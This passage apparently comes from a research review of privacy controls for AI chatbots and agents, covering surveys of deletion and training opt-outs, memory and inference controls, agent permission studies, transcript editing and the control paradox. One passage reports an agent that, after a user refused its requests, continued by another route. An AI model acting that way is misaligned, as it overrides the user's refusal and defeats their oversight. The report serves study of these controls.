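| Control | Willingness to use | Perceived protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the account and all data | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
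| Anonymous chat (not saved to history) | −0.34 | −0.47 | −0.21 |
| Use without logging in | −0.77 | −0.97 | −1.24 |
| Control over sharing | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.68 |
| Memory toggle | −0.92 | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| Extra login step, such as a text message code | −0.93 | 0.05 | −0.56 |
| Training opt-out | −1.16 | −1.40 | −0.61 |
| Processing on the user's device | −1.39 | −1.04 | −1.17 |

Differences from deletion smaller than 0.4 were not statistically significant. The numbers are on a logarithmic scale, so the −1.40 for the training opt-out means that its odds of a rating above any given point were about a quarter of those for deletion (*e*<sup>−1.40</sup> ≈ 0.25).

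All these effects are relative to deletion, not to having no control. Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write as if the training opt-out made people feel less protected than they would without it, and the table doesn't show that. The participants did compare each control with its absence, but the researchers have not published the raw ratings. Their model still allows a rough estimate. If β is a control's number in the table, the share of people who say that it increases their sense of protection is

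share = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.77 − β</sup>)

where −0.77 is the model's published boundary between the neutral answer and the first positive one. For deletion this gives 68%, and for the training opt-out 35%. The same method, with the boundary for negative answers, suggests that 8% felt less protected with deletion and 25% with the opt-out. So the opt-out probably reassured more people than it worried, but it worried about three times as many as deletion did. On-device processing made about 47% more willing to use the chatbot and 15% less willing, against 78% and 4% for deletion. These estimates are for a white participant asked about anxiety who had average comfort in confiding in chatbots, and the actual shares will differ.

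The reasons people gave partly explain the order. Deletion was familiar, and 46% of those who saw it had used it to remove emotional conversations. A majority of all participants said that choosing what stays was essential to their willingness to use a chatbot. One compared it to a locked diary. Some people's reasons had little to do with the provider, such as not wanting to come across a record of their worst days. People liked anonymous chat nearly as much for the same reason, and one was glad to avoid a "cringe archive".

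On-device processing can keep the text from the provider altogether. The control was described as a choice over whether the AI's computations ran on the device or in the cloud, and this description confused 33 people. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another thought it was about speed. Some who understood it expected a less capable chatbot. Of those who saw this control, 4% had ever used it in such conversations, compared with 14% for the training opt-out.

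The opt-out also worried some people because its description was the first they had heard that a company might train on their conversations, and the offer to stop it did not always reassure them. Others were unsure whether training would change only their own chatbot or everyone's. One participant feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". Another 24 understood the switch but disliked learning that the company could profit from their distress without paying them. The low rating therefore partly reflects what people thought of training itself. A company that trained on chats without mentioning it might get better ratings, but that would not justify hiding the switch.

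People's views of the two login controls depended on whom they feared. They rated the extra login step about as protective as deletion, mostly because they thought of a "snoopy spouse" or a relative who knew their phone's password. They were much less willing to use it, since some did not want to look for a code while they were upset. Others feared the account itself because it ties what they say to their identity. They saw using a chatbot without logging in as a protection, while people in the first group wondered how a chat could be secure without a password. Of the other switches in the table, only deletion and anonymous chat would do much against a spouse holding an unlocked phone.

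Control over sharing also did badly. Thirty-five people said they feared making a chat public by accident, a reasonable worry after the discoverable chats of 2025. One of them said they would feel better if the chatbot had no sharing function.

About a third of participants (34.2%) said they doubted that privacy controls did what they promised, and 59 (16.7%) thought that no control could protect them in any meaningful way. One of the 59 said the only protection deletion gave was "protecting your AI girlfriend from your wife." Even so, 32.8% of participants said that controls would help them to be more open, including 40 people who also doubted that the controls worked as promised.

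The study has limits that affect the ranking. Participants rated imaginary chatbots while calm enough to complete a survey, and all of them already confided in chatbots, so the sample excludes people who avoid chatbots because of privacy. Each description was a single sentence. Kwesi and colleagues suggest replacing the technical description of on-device processing with "Your conversations never leave your device", but they did not test that wording. On-device processing might have ranked much higher with it, so its place at the bottom may be due as much to how apps describe it as to how much people want it.

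## Controls over what an assistant remembers, infers and passes on

Even if Laura Benton masks every name in a message and opts out of training, her chatbot may still use information that the message doesn't contain. Suppose she asked about the side effects of her epilepsy medicine in spring and wants help with a job application in autumn. If the chatbot saved her diagnosis to its memory, checking her autumn message won't remove it, because the message doesn't mention it. The chatbot may also have inferred things she never typed, such as that she is worried about losing her job. If it is an agent, an assistant that acts through other services, it may find a hospital appointment in her calendar and pass it to a travel site.

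### Memories and conclusions

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memories from inferences in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* A memory is a fact the system extracts from something the user wrote, such as "has epilepsy". An inference is a conclusion the user never stated, which a model reaches by combining such facts with general knowledge. For example, a user might ask for help with an email requesting sick leave without mentioning their rank at work or how they get on with their manager, but a model can plausibly guess both.

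People can switch memory off, or read saved memories and delete them one by one. Inferences are harder to manage because they may exist only while the model is composing an answer, leaving no entry to delete. Removing details from the prompt helps only partly, since a model can often infer them from the rest of the text.

Permission to use data raises the same problem, because phones ask people for consent to read their photos but not to draw conclusions from them. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a phone app that asked 465 people for access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location. The app uploaded the current location, up to 5,000 contacts and only ten photos, favouring folders with names such as "private" or "secret". Language models then guessed sensitive facts about each person and gave reasons for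 the guesses. A contact's organisation field could be enough to reveal a relationship, as in "John Smith, Tinder". The guesses were often accurate and invasive, and seeing them significantly changed how willing participants said they were to share such data in future.

### How 18 people judged what a model inferred

In a similar study, Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, who exported their chat histories and loaded them into a research tool. The tool extracted facts from their messages and used them to generate inferences in six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each inference came with a confidence score, a sensitivity score and links to the messages it was based on. Participants chose the inference that stood out to them in each category, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest,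 giving 215 inferences in all.

People were mostly curious. They rated 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for 12 that they found intrusive but unsurprising. One woman's chat history suggested that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute this, but she hadn't expected her chats to reveal it.

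Of the inferences that made people uncomfortable, 22 were wrong and 15 were right. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had asked about something once, and the tool inferred a habit. She wanted to be able to answer, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Correcting such mistakes would improve both her privacy and the chatbot's answers, so the privacy-utility trade-off built into sliders and curves need not apply here.

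Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference, from 1 to 5.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot provider improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other services act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Which company received the information mattered more to participants than what the information was about. One participant was comfortable with the provider because he felt he had already "consented and signed away that violation" in return for help with his emails, a deal he had not made with anyone else. The ratings can't separate objections to the other companies from objections to what those companies would do, because each question paired one recipient with one use. About half the participants found the idea of a third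 party that takes actions too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

One interview participant divided his information into three zones: nobody could use anything about his personal life, the provider could see his everyday tasks but not use them to personalise answers, and his professional goals were open to personalisation. Another wanted the provider to ask every time before sharing anything with another company. Others wanted inferences to expire when the task was over. Monteiro and colleagues propose controls based on these preferences. People could accept or reject an inference when the model draws it, then correct it, restrict it or give it an expiry date while the provider keeps it, and approve each company that wants to use it. The researchers argue that a single opt-out does not fit these different concerns.

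That would be a lot of work for someone with years of chats, and Monteiro and colleagues leave open how much of that work saved preferences could handle. Their results may also be more positive than they would be for most people. Fifteen of the participants used chatbots daily, and people who would dread seeing such a profile are unlikely to volunteer for the study. The tool also shows what a model could infer from a chat history, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers.

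### A dashboard for the model's picture of the user

An earlier prototype, TalkTuner, took its readings from inside the model that was answering. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. At each of its layers, this model represents a piece of text as 5,120 numbers. The researchers generated thousands of conversations in which a language model played a user of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each group from those numbers. If *x* is the list of numbers and *θ* a list of weights that the probe has learned, the probability that the user belongs to the group is

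*p* = *σ*(*θ* · *x*)

where *θ* · *x* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and *σ* converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. On generated conversations that the probes had not seen, they were right 94–98% of the time.

Changing the model's picture works in the opposite direction. TalkTuner adds a list of numbers *v* that points towards the chosen group:

new *x* = *x* + *N* · *v*

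*N* sets the strength of the push, which the researchers applied at ten of the model's layers with *N* set to 8. They found that this affected answers in unexpected ways. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when the user's class was set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

The dashboard beside the chat shows the model's current estimate of the four attributes, with a percentage for each, and arrows let the user set an attribute and get a new answer. Nineteen people used the prototype to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the model's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). The researchers did not ask participants their social class, so they couldn't check that estimate.

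Participants strongly wanted to see what the model had inferred about them (6.1 out of 7) and to use the buttons (6.0). Seven said the chatbot became more transparent. Five found it uncomfortable to see the inferences, although one of them preferred that to "having it be invisible". Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, which made her trust the chatbot less. When another participant set the user's class to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

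The dashboard gives people control over the answers they get, but little over their data. If Benton told it that she was a man, the provider would still have her messages. Its probes can detect only the four attributes they were trained on, which don't include health, so it could not show whether the model had inferred her epilepsy. Only the provider of a commercial chatbot could offer such a display, because users have no access to the model's internal numbers. Most of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and more than half had an advanced degree.

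### Chatbots connected to other services

Monteiro and colleagues' participants trusted the provider more than other companies. People distinguish less clearly between the two when they imagine a chatbot connected to other services. When Wang and colleagues had people book hotels, participants trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini, even though ChatGPT relied on an outside company. Privacy researchers, however, have usually found that people worry less when one company does everything. Wang and colleagues warn that participants' greater trust in ChatGPT did not necessarily mean they understood more accurately where it sent their data.

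*Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Liu, Li and Yao, 2026) reports on two surveys, in which 486 people judged scenarios, and 16 interviews. When a chatbot used data for personalisation, participants sometimes trusted a combination of companies more than a single one. When data was shared externally, they felt more in control if the chatbot and its connected services belonged to the same company. Liu and colleagues call these patterns paradoxical.

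They may be less so if trust and control measure different things. Benton could trust a hotel site to use her booking properly and still not know how to get her data back from it. If one company runs everything, she at least knows which account to open. If this is right, people answer differently when asked whether a service may use their data to personalise answers and whether the data may leave the company. A single switch for "connected apps" combines the two questions.

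The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that Gemini and Grok are by design parts of larger groups of services. Even when a user has a single account, their data moves between these services, sometimes under the responsibility of separate companies or divisions. Users usually can't tell who may see their conversations or for how long.

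### Which data people let an agent share

An agent may need data that its user never types. To book a flight, it might take Benton's date of birth from memory, the dates from her calendar and her card number from a saved account. If the booking service asks for "relevant" details, the agent might add a passport number that a domestic flight doesn't require. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that phone permissions suit agents poorly. The agent doesn't know in advance what a task will need, so it can't ask for everything at installation, and asking at every step defeats the purpose of having an agent.

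Wu and colleagues asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether it could share particular data with a particular service. They could answer "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" or "No, never share". In five scenarios, the researchers added data that the task didn't need, and every scenario carried a warning that the assistant might collect too much.

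People chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11% of the time, so in more than half of cases they wanted to decide again later. They chose "always share" 56% of the time for entertainment but 22% for finance. For travel, they chose it 44% of the time for calendar data but only 18% for files from a cloud drive, because the files included passport scans. Participants were most consistent about entertainment, where about 85% either allowed everything or refused everything, compared with 32–44% for shopping, finance and travel.

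People were not good at spotting unnecessary requests. They shared the data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that the task needed it, and still shared it 38% of the time when they realised that it didn't. Unnecessary requests did make some people stricter. In the scenarios with unnecessary data, 79% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% in the ordinary scenarios, even though there were three times as many ordinary ones. The assistants were all imaginary, and the researchers had deliberately reminded participants of privacy at the start.

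### How often people approve what an agent asks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes an August 2026 study of 113 US adults from outside the software industry. In a scenario set during a working day, they supervised an imaginary agent through 18 actions, such as handling emails and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

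| Share of cases in which the action went ahead | Approve each action | Model refers doubtful actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |
| Reading private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| All seven unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. They set 81% of the rules to "ask", which left each decision until the action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule and people approved the other 133. Yet all three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between them.

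Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% of the people who reviewed every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as unrequested. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment had finished, to even up the group sizes. A "never" rule also does not guarantee that an agent will stop. In a separate technical test, a model that sorted tools into categories failed to stop 14% of the tools that such a rule should have blocked.

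Yan didn't measure whether people read the requests. Those who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is enough to read a short description. Real agents can ask for approval far more than 18 times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 agent incident reports and found that 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the user's files, so reading it would not have helped much. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how common automatic approval is.

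A refusal can also achieve less than the user intends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners handle permissions, describes one who refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The paper also warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline and be poor evidence of what the person wants, which matters for any software that learns from approvals.

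### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues built such software to reduce the number of questions. Their system gives a language model a person's past decisions, age group, experience with AI and views on privacy. It adds suggestions based on the decisions of people who answered similarly. They tested it on 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were to share, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69% of the time.

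| Information available to the system | Share of requests it decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answers "share") | 100% | 69% |
| Personal details but no past decisions | 100% | 67% |
| Decisions on 1–4 earlier tasks | 100% | 78% |
| Decisions on 4–16 earlier tasks | 100% | 85% |
| The same, but it decides only when most confident | 26% | 94% |

The system was useful only once it had seen some of the person's own decisions. If Benton's assistant then answered 100 requests for her, it would get about 15 wrong, refusing about ten that she would have allowed and sharing data in about five cases where she would have refused. If it answered only when most confident, it would make one or two mistakes but leave 74 requests for her to decide. Wu and colleagues suggest setting stricter thresholds for sensitive subjects and letting users revoke permissions.

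These figures cover only the "always" and "never" answers. The researchers left out the larger group of cases in which people wanted to be asked again, which are probably the hardest to predict. The system was also most accurate where people agreed. It was right every time about sharing hobbies but only 59% of the time about payment details, where people differed widely and most of its mistakes were refusals.

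*PrivacySIM* tests models on the harder task of predicting people's exact answers without seeing any of their earlier privacy decisions. It includes 1,000 real people from five studies, including 200 from Wu and colleagues' experiment. Flemings and Annavaram gave nine language models information about each person's demographics, experience with AI and privacy attitudes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40% of the answers. This is better than guessing, since most questions had four or five possible answers, but not accurate enough for a model to answer on someone's behalf. With no information about the person, the models averaged 35%, and adding experience and attitudes raised the average only to 39%.

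People's stated views on privacy often predicted what they would share less well than their experience with AI did, because many share more or less than those views suggest. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, although they are the most likely to use an agent. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference, so models released since then may not do much better without more information about each person.

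The missing information is mostly the person's own past decisions. An assistant that collected them would hold a detailed record of what its user considers private. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that manage privacy for people, calls it a fundamental paradox that such an agent needs extensive access to personal information in order to protect it.

### Trusting an agent that one helped to build

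People might be able to close the gap by correcting the agent themselves. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, on home energy rather than privacy. A language model wrote a description of each person from their survey answers about their values, personality and home. In an interview lasting about an hour, participants corrected the description, compared their own answers to three scenarios with the agent's, and refined the description where the answers differed. Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well.

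Fell then gave the participants and their agents five new scenarios, separately. Agreement between each person and their agent ranged from complete to almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did, and the agents were more likely to choose "strongly" answers. The agents' answers also resembled each other much more than the participants' answers did. One proposal was to slow down electric car charging when renewable power was low. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed about supporting it, the agent was in favour and the person against. The interviews had not covered cars, so the agents used general arguments about the electricity grid, while people thought about needing the car in an emergency.

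The participants never saw these comparisons, but they had seen their agent improve during the interview. Fell argues that this, together with pride in having helped to make the agent, could lead them to trust it more than its performance justified. A few changed their own view to match the agent's. But Fell had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help, so the study can't show that taking part caused the trust. People also give different answers to the same question on different days, especially about unfamiliar subjects, so some of the mismatch may not have been due to the agent.

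A permission assistant could create the same impression. Benton might test hers on her hobbies and calendar, see it answer correctly, and then let it decide about her medical records, which she had never tested it on. She would notice if it withheld something a booking needed, because the booking would fail, but she might not notice if it shared her diagnosis with a travel site. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that agents show users which resources they accessed, along with any important or unexpected actions. Such a list could reveal the mistake to Benton, but only after the travel site had her diagnosis.

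## Whether feeling in control means being protected

The three groups who supervised Yan's imaginary agent felt about equally in control, although one group let through many more unrequested actions than another. Most studies of privacy controls for chatbots could not have found such a gap, because they measured mainly how people felt. The people who tried Adanonymizer rated the control and protection it gave them. The 354 people who compared account settings rated imaginary chatbots, so there was no disclosure to count. *Disclose with Care* is an exception because it measured both how much control people felt they had and the residual disclosure, meaning the personal information that remained after they had used a control.

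### Editing an interview afterwards

The researchers built EDIT, a chatbot that interviews people and then lets them edit the transcript. The interviews covered a mildly awkward subject, using AI to get a job. The 188 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, were American adults who had used AI to prepare for a job interview or during one. The chatbot first asked about education and work, including where and when participants studied for their degree, who employed them, and someone they had learned a lot from. Later it asked about AI, ending with uses they had hidden from employers, friends or family. Participants could skip any question.

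The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group of 66 submitted their transcripts unchanged. Another 62 could change anything in theirs but got no help, which the researchers call free editing. The other 60 could also change anything, and EDIT underlined in red whatever a language model had identified as personal information. Clicking on an underlined detail opened a card that explained the risk and gave options to replace the detail, make it more general or leave it alone.

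Unlike Rescriber, EDIT runs after the conversation ends, so it doesn't interrupt, and people can see in one place the details that together might identify them.

However, reviewing afterwards protects people against fewer readers. By the time participants could edit their answers, the researchers' server and the OpenAI models that ran the interview had already received them. If Laura Benton reviewed the request for her letter in this way, the chatbot's provider would already have her diagnosis. The method would suit moments when someone new is about to see an old conversation, such as before she shares a link to it.

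### What people removed

| | No editing | Free editing | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifiers per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifiers through editing | None | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Answer quality, from 0 to 8 | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |
| Agreement that editing improved their sense of privacy control, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.92 | 4.08 |

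The researchers counted many kinds of identifiers, including names, dates, workplaces and qualifications. The number of identifiers differed between the groups by far more than chance would explain.

People who edited without help changed 24 messages, compared with 148 in the group that had suggestions. Only seven of those 24 edits hid anything. In the others, people corrected typing errors or changed or expanded their answers, which explains how editing could slightly increase the number of identifiers. People with suggestions mostly clicked to accept them, replacing details with labels in 111 messages and making them vaguer in 35. A few improved on the suggestion. One accepted "a major city" in place of "Bay area" and then changed it to "Northern California", which is more informative but still less precise than the original.

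The researchers credit the suggestions with making people aware of risky details and making those details easy to remove. They also point out that the default was to leave the transcript alone, and many people stick with a default. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the red underlining and the one-click buttons always appeared together. A group that saw the underlining but had to type its own changes would have helped separate them.

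The people who disclosed the most removed the smallest share of their identifiers. Among participants with suggestions, the quarter with the fewest identifiers started with 3.5 on average and removed 62% of them. The quarter with the most started with 13.3 and removed 36%, which would leave about 8.5, more than twice what the lowest quarter had before editing. Across the whole group of 60, though, the correlation between a person's starting count and the share they removed was weak (−0.21) and could be due to chance.

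Part of the gap between the groups also seems to predate the editing. If 0.107 identifiers per message remained after a cut of 41.2%, the group with suggestions must have started with about

0.107 / (1 − 0.412) ≈ 0.18

The same calculation gives 0.25 for free editing, and the group that could not edit had 0.247. So almost half of the final gap between the group with suggestions and the group without editing existed before anyone edited. This estimate is rough because the researchers may have averaged the 41.2% differently. The groups may have differed by chance. The researchers had also told the group with suggestions in advance that AI would check the transcript for privacy, which may have made people more careful in the interview.

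### Who counted the identifiers

*Disclose with Care* describes only one program that detects personal information, the one that made the suggestions. The researchers don't explain how they counted the identifiers in the final transcripts, and they report no manual check. If they used the same program to count them, the 41.2% is probably too high.

Suppose a group's transcripts contain 100 personal details and the detector finds 88 of them, the share that GPT-4o found in Rescriber's tests. If people remove 41.2% of the details the detector shows them, they remove about 36. The detector would then find 52 remaining details, but 64 would actually remain, so the true reduction is 36%. With a detector that finds only 63% of details, as the smaller Llama model did, it would be 26%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would get a perfect score no matter how many details the detector had missed.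 The calculation assumes that people remove nothing the detector misses, which seems close to the truth, given how little they removed without help.

Some of the results for free editing are also hard to reconcile. The published percentages appear to correspond to 26 edits, of which five reduced the number of identifiers, but the researchers report that 14 people, or 22.6% of the group, reduced theirs. The counting program may have given different totals for the same text on different runs, much as GPT-4o flagged different details on a second run for one of Rescriber's testers. If so, the 2.6% increase may be mostly noise.

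None of this overturns the main result. People with suggestions edited six times as many messages, and nearly all those edits hid something. But people who marked up the transcripts without knowing which group each came from would give a better measure of the size of the effect.

Even a perfect count would not show whether a stranger could still identify the speaker from what was left, and the researchers acknowledge this limit.

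### Similar ratings, different transcripts

People who edited with suggestions and people who edited without them felt similarly in control (4.08 and 3.92, not a statistically significant difference). The two groups also gave nearly the same ratings for how well they understood how to protect their privacy (4.12 and 4.11) and how confident they were about what they had shared (3.97 and 4.00). The researchers conclude that free editing may create a false sense of safety.

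Another interpretation is that the free editors were right to feel in control, because they could change every word of their transcripts. They didn't use that control to hide much, and some may not have wanted to. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and the topic was less sensitive than an illness, for example. After the editing, the researchers asked both groups for permission to keep the original transcripts. Everyone agreed, although they could have refused without losing any pay. This included participants who had just replaced their employer's name with a label. They may have made that change with later readers in mind, or they may have accepted the suggestions mainly because EDIT put them on the screen.

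The ratings can't show that either kind of editing made people feel more in control, because the researchers didn't ask the group that couldn't edit about control. All three groups rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the chatbot, and these ratings did not differ significantly. The wording about control was also leading, since the researchers asked people whether the editing features had "improved my sense of privacy control." Someone who found the features pleasant could agree without having thought about control before.

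The ratings also do not show that the two kinds of editing felt the same, because with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly range from about 0.2 points in favour of free editing to 0.5 points in favour of suggestions.

Hiding details did not noticeably harm the interviews. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance, clarity and specificity, and the researchers multiplied the three scores. Answers with AI suggestions scored almost the same as unedited ones, and the researchers report no significant difference among the three groups. The free editors may have had a slight advantage, but they changed too few messages for editing to explain it. These scores measure how useful the answers were to researchers studying AI in job interviews, who had little need for a teacher's name. Unlike Benton, the participants weren't asking the chatbot for anything, so they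 lost nothing by withholding details.

### When more control leads to more disclosure

The free editors in EDIT ended up about where they would have been without a control, but an older set of experiments suggests that a control can leave people worse off. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2012), in *Misplaced Confidences*, call this the control paradox and compare it to the finding that people drive more recklessly when they wear a seat belt, which cancels part of the protection.

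Their explanation depends on what people control. A person decides whether to release information, sometimes who can access it, and rarely how others use it. Most of the harm comes from use, but the person is deciding about release at the time. Brandimarte and colleagues predicted that people who feel in control of release would pay less attention to access and use. With a chatbot, Benton might hide two names, feel that she had dealt with privacy, and describe her seizures in more detail than she otherwise would.

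They tested this in experiments on students at a North American university. In the first, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site. Half learned that the site would publish their profile. The others learned that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which gave them less control over publication but also halved the risk. Students who were certain of publication answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, compared with 61.5% for the others.

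A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Adding faculty to the audience led students to answer fewer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made much less difference when it was certain. Students were more worried about a profile that might be published to other students than about one that would definitely be published to students and faculty.

These two experiments took control away by letting chance decide whether a profile appeared, and people may simply dislike that uncertainty. The third experiment is a better guide to privacy settings because it added control. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, with the answers to be published without names in a research bulletin.

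| What students could decide | Rise in the share of answers they gave and allowed to be published |
|---|---|
| Only whether to answer; answering meant permission | Comparison group |
| One box to allow publication of all answers | 25 percentage points |
| One box for answers, and others for gender, age and country of birth | 24 points |
| A separate box for each answer | 36 points |

All the boxes started empty, so the increase in disclosure did not come from people leaving preset ticks in place. Everyone who had a single box for all their answers ticked it. Everyone who was asked about gender, age and country of birth allowed all three, a combination that makes a person much easier to identify. The separate boxes, which most resemble item-by-item review, led to the most disclosure.

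The students with boxes also said they were less worried about privacy, but this accounted for only an eighth to a quarter of the increase in disclosure, so most of it had some other cause. For example, ticking a box may feel like part of completing the form. The students were young and the surveys were short. The researchers also note that no objective standard shows whether people disclosed too much. Some students may have been comfortable with a research bulletin reporting anonymously that they had once stolen something.

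### Whether the paradox holds up

Brandimarte and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the second experiment with a different audience, and when they ran the third with publication as the default. Evidence from outside their laboratory is less direct. *Assessing the Impact of Granular Privacy Controls on Content Sharing and Disclosure* examined what Facebook users did after the company introduced more detailed settings in December 2009. On average, they posted more on walls and sent fewer private messages. That fits the control paradox, but it could also be a sensible response, since someone who can limit a post to close friends has less need for a private message.

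EDIT also tests the paradox, because both editing groups knew before the interview that they could edit it later. If the paradox applied, they should have disclosed more identifiers from the start than people who could not edit. By the estimates above, the free editors disclosed about as many, and the group with suggestions disclosed fewer. Their messages were also about as long. The test is weak because participants had not yet seen the editing tools, and because counting identifiers does not measure how candid people are about sensitive matters.

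In a review of earlier experiments, *Order of Control and Perceived Control over Personal Information* (2020) suggests that the control paradox depends on the kind of control. In one study, people given complex privacy controls may have felt less in control and disclosed less. Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of disclosure on social networks, none of them on the control paradox. Of the original effects, 32.5% replicated exactly and 67.5% were significant in the same direction. But the expected link between worrying about privacy and disclosing less did not replicate. Instead, people who worried more disclosed more.

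In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) concludes from an online field experiment that people's privacy worries and behaviour seem inconsistent because people face deep uncertainty about the risk. If so, someone deciding about a chatbot has no reliable sense of danger for a privacy control to weaken or strengthen.

Some researchers now use AI models to imitate participants in such experiments. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes the control paradox in a benchmark for simulated users. A model might reproduce the pattern only because its training data included a famous paper about it, so these simulations can't replace a replication with people.

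### Controls that do nothing

People can also feel better because of a control that has no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people a slider that was supposed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity, but for some of them it showed posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether it worked or not. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no slider. People also often took responsibility when the results weren't what they expected.

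Some of the same researchers later found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed for one minute. One group had no slider, one had a working slider, one had a dummy slider, one had a button that only swapped the first two threads, and one had a randomly ordered feed with no slider. Satisfaction in the two groups that differed most was only about 0.13 points apart on a seven-point scale. The researchers also studied 123 people who browsed their own Twitter accounts, as in the original study, and again found little difference.

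Hsu and colleagues suspect that the dummy slider in the original study was of some use. That study showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave people new ones to read. In the later study, people could scroll as far as they liked, and the slider added little.

The feeling of control was easier to produce than satisfaction. Only about three in ten people in the main experiment used their slider. Using the dummy slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, at least as large an effect as the working slider had. But people chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been different to begin with. Among the 123, people with a slider tended to feel more in control even if they never touched it. The free editors in EDIT may have been similar, since most of them changed nothing but still rated their control close to 4 out of 5 on average.

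Privacy settings are harder to judge than feed controls, because a popularity slider changes the posts a person sees, while a chatbot looks the same after someone opts out of training. Hsu and colleagues mention a Facebook setting that appeared to limit data sharing to friends, even though the company still shared the data with apps those friends used. This led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. Hsu and colleagues also cite research in which some users thought that opting out of personalised ads would stop Facebook from tracking them.

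Choice does not always create an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it really did make that outcome more likely. This finding may not extend to privacy settings, because users can't see whether a switch has any effect. The experiments involved choices such as picking one of several lottery tickets, where people could see that the odds were equal.

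### What a better test would include

No study discussed here combines everything needed to find out whether a control that feels protective actually protects.

| Study | Group without the control | Dummy control | Feelings | Disclosure | What others can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Disclose with Care* | Yes | No | Yes, but no control rating from the group without editing | Yes | No |
| Brandimarte and colleagues, third experiment | Partly; people could skip questions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
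| Hsu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant to a feed | Not relevant to a feed |
| Krčo and colleagues' test of anonymisers | Yes, unedited text | No | No | Not by real users | Yes |

A placebo version of Benton's review tool could offer the same buttons and underline as many phrases as the real one, but choose harmless phrases such as "please write a letter". If people rated it as highly as the working tool, their ratings would be weak evidence of protection. Rescriber's testers came close to this result by accident when they gave similar ratings to its stronger and weaker versions.

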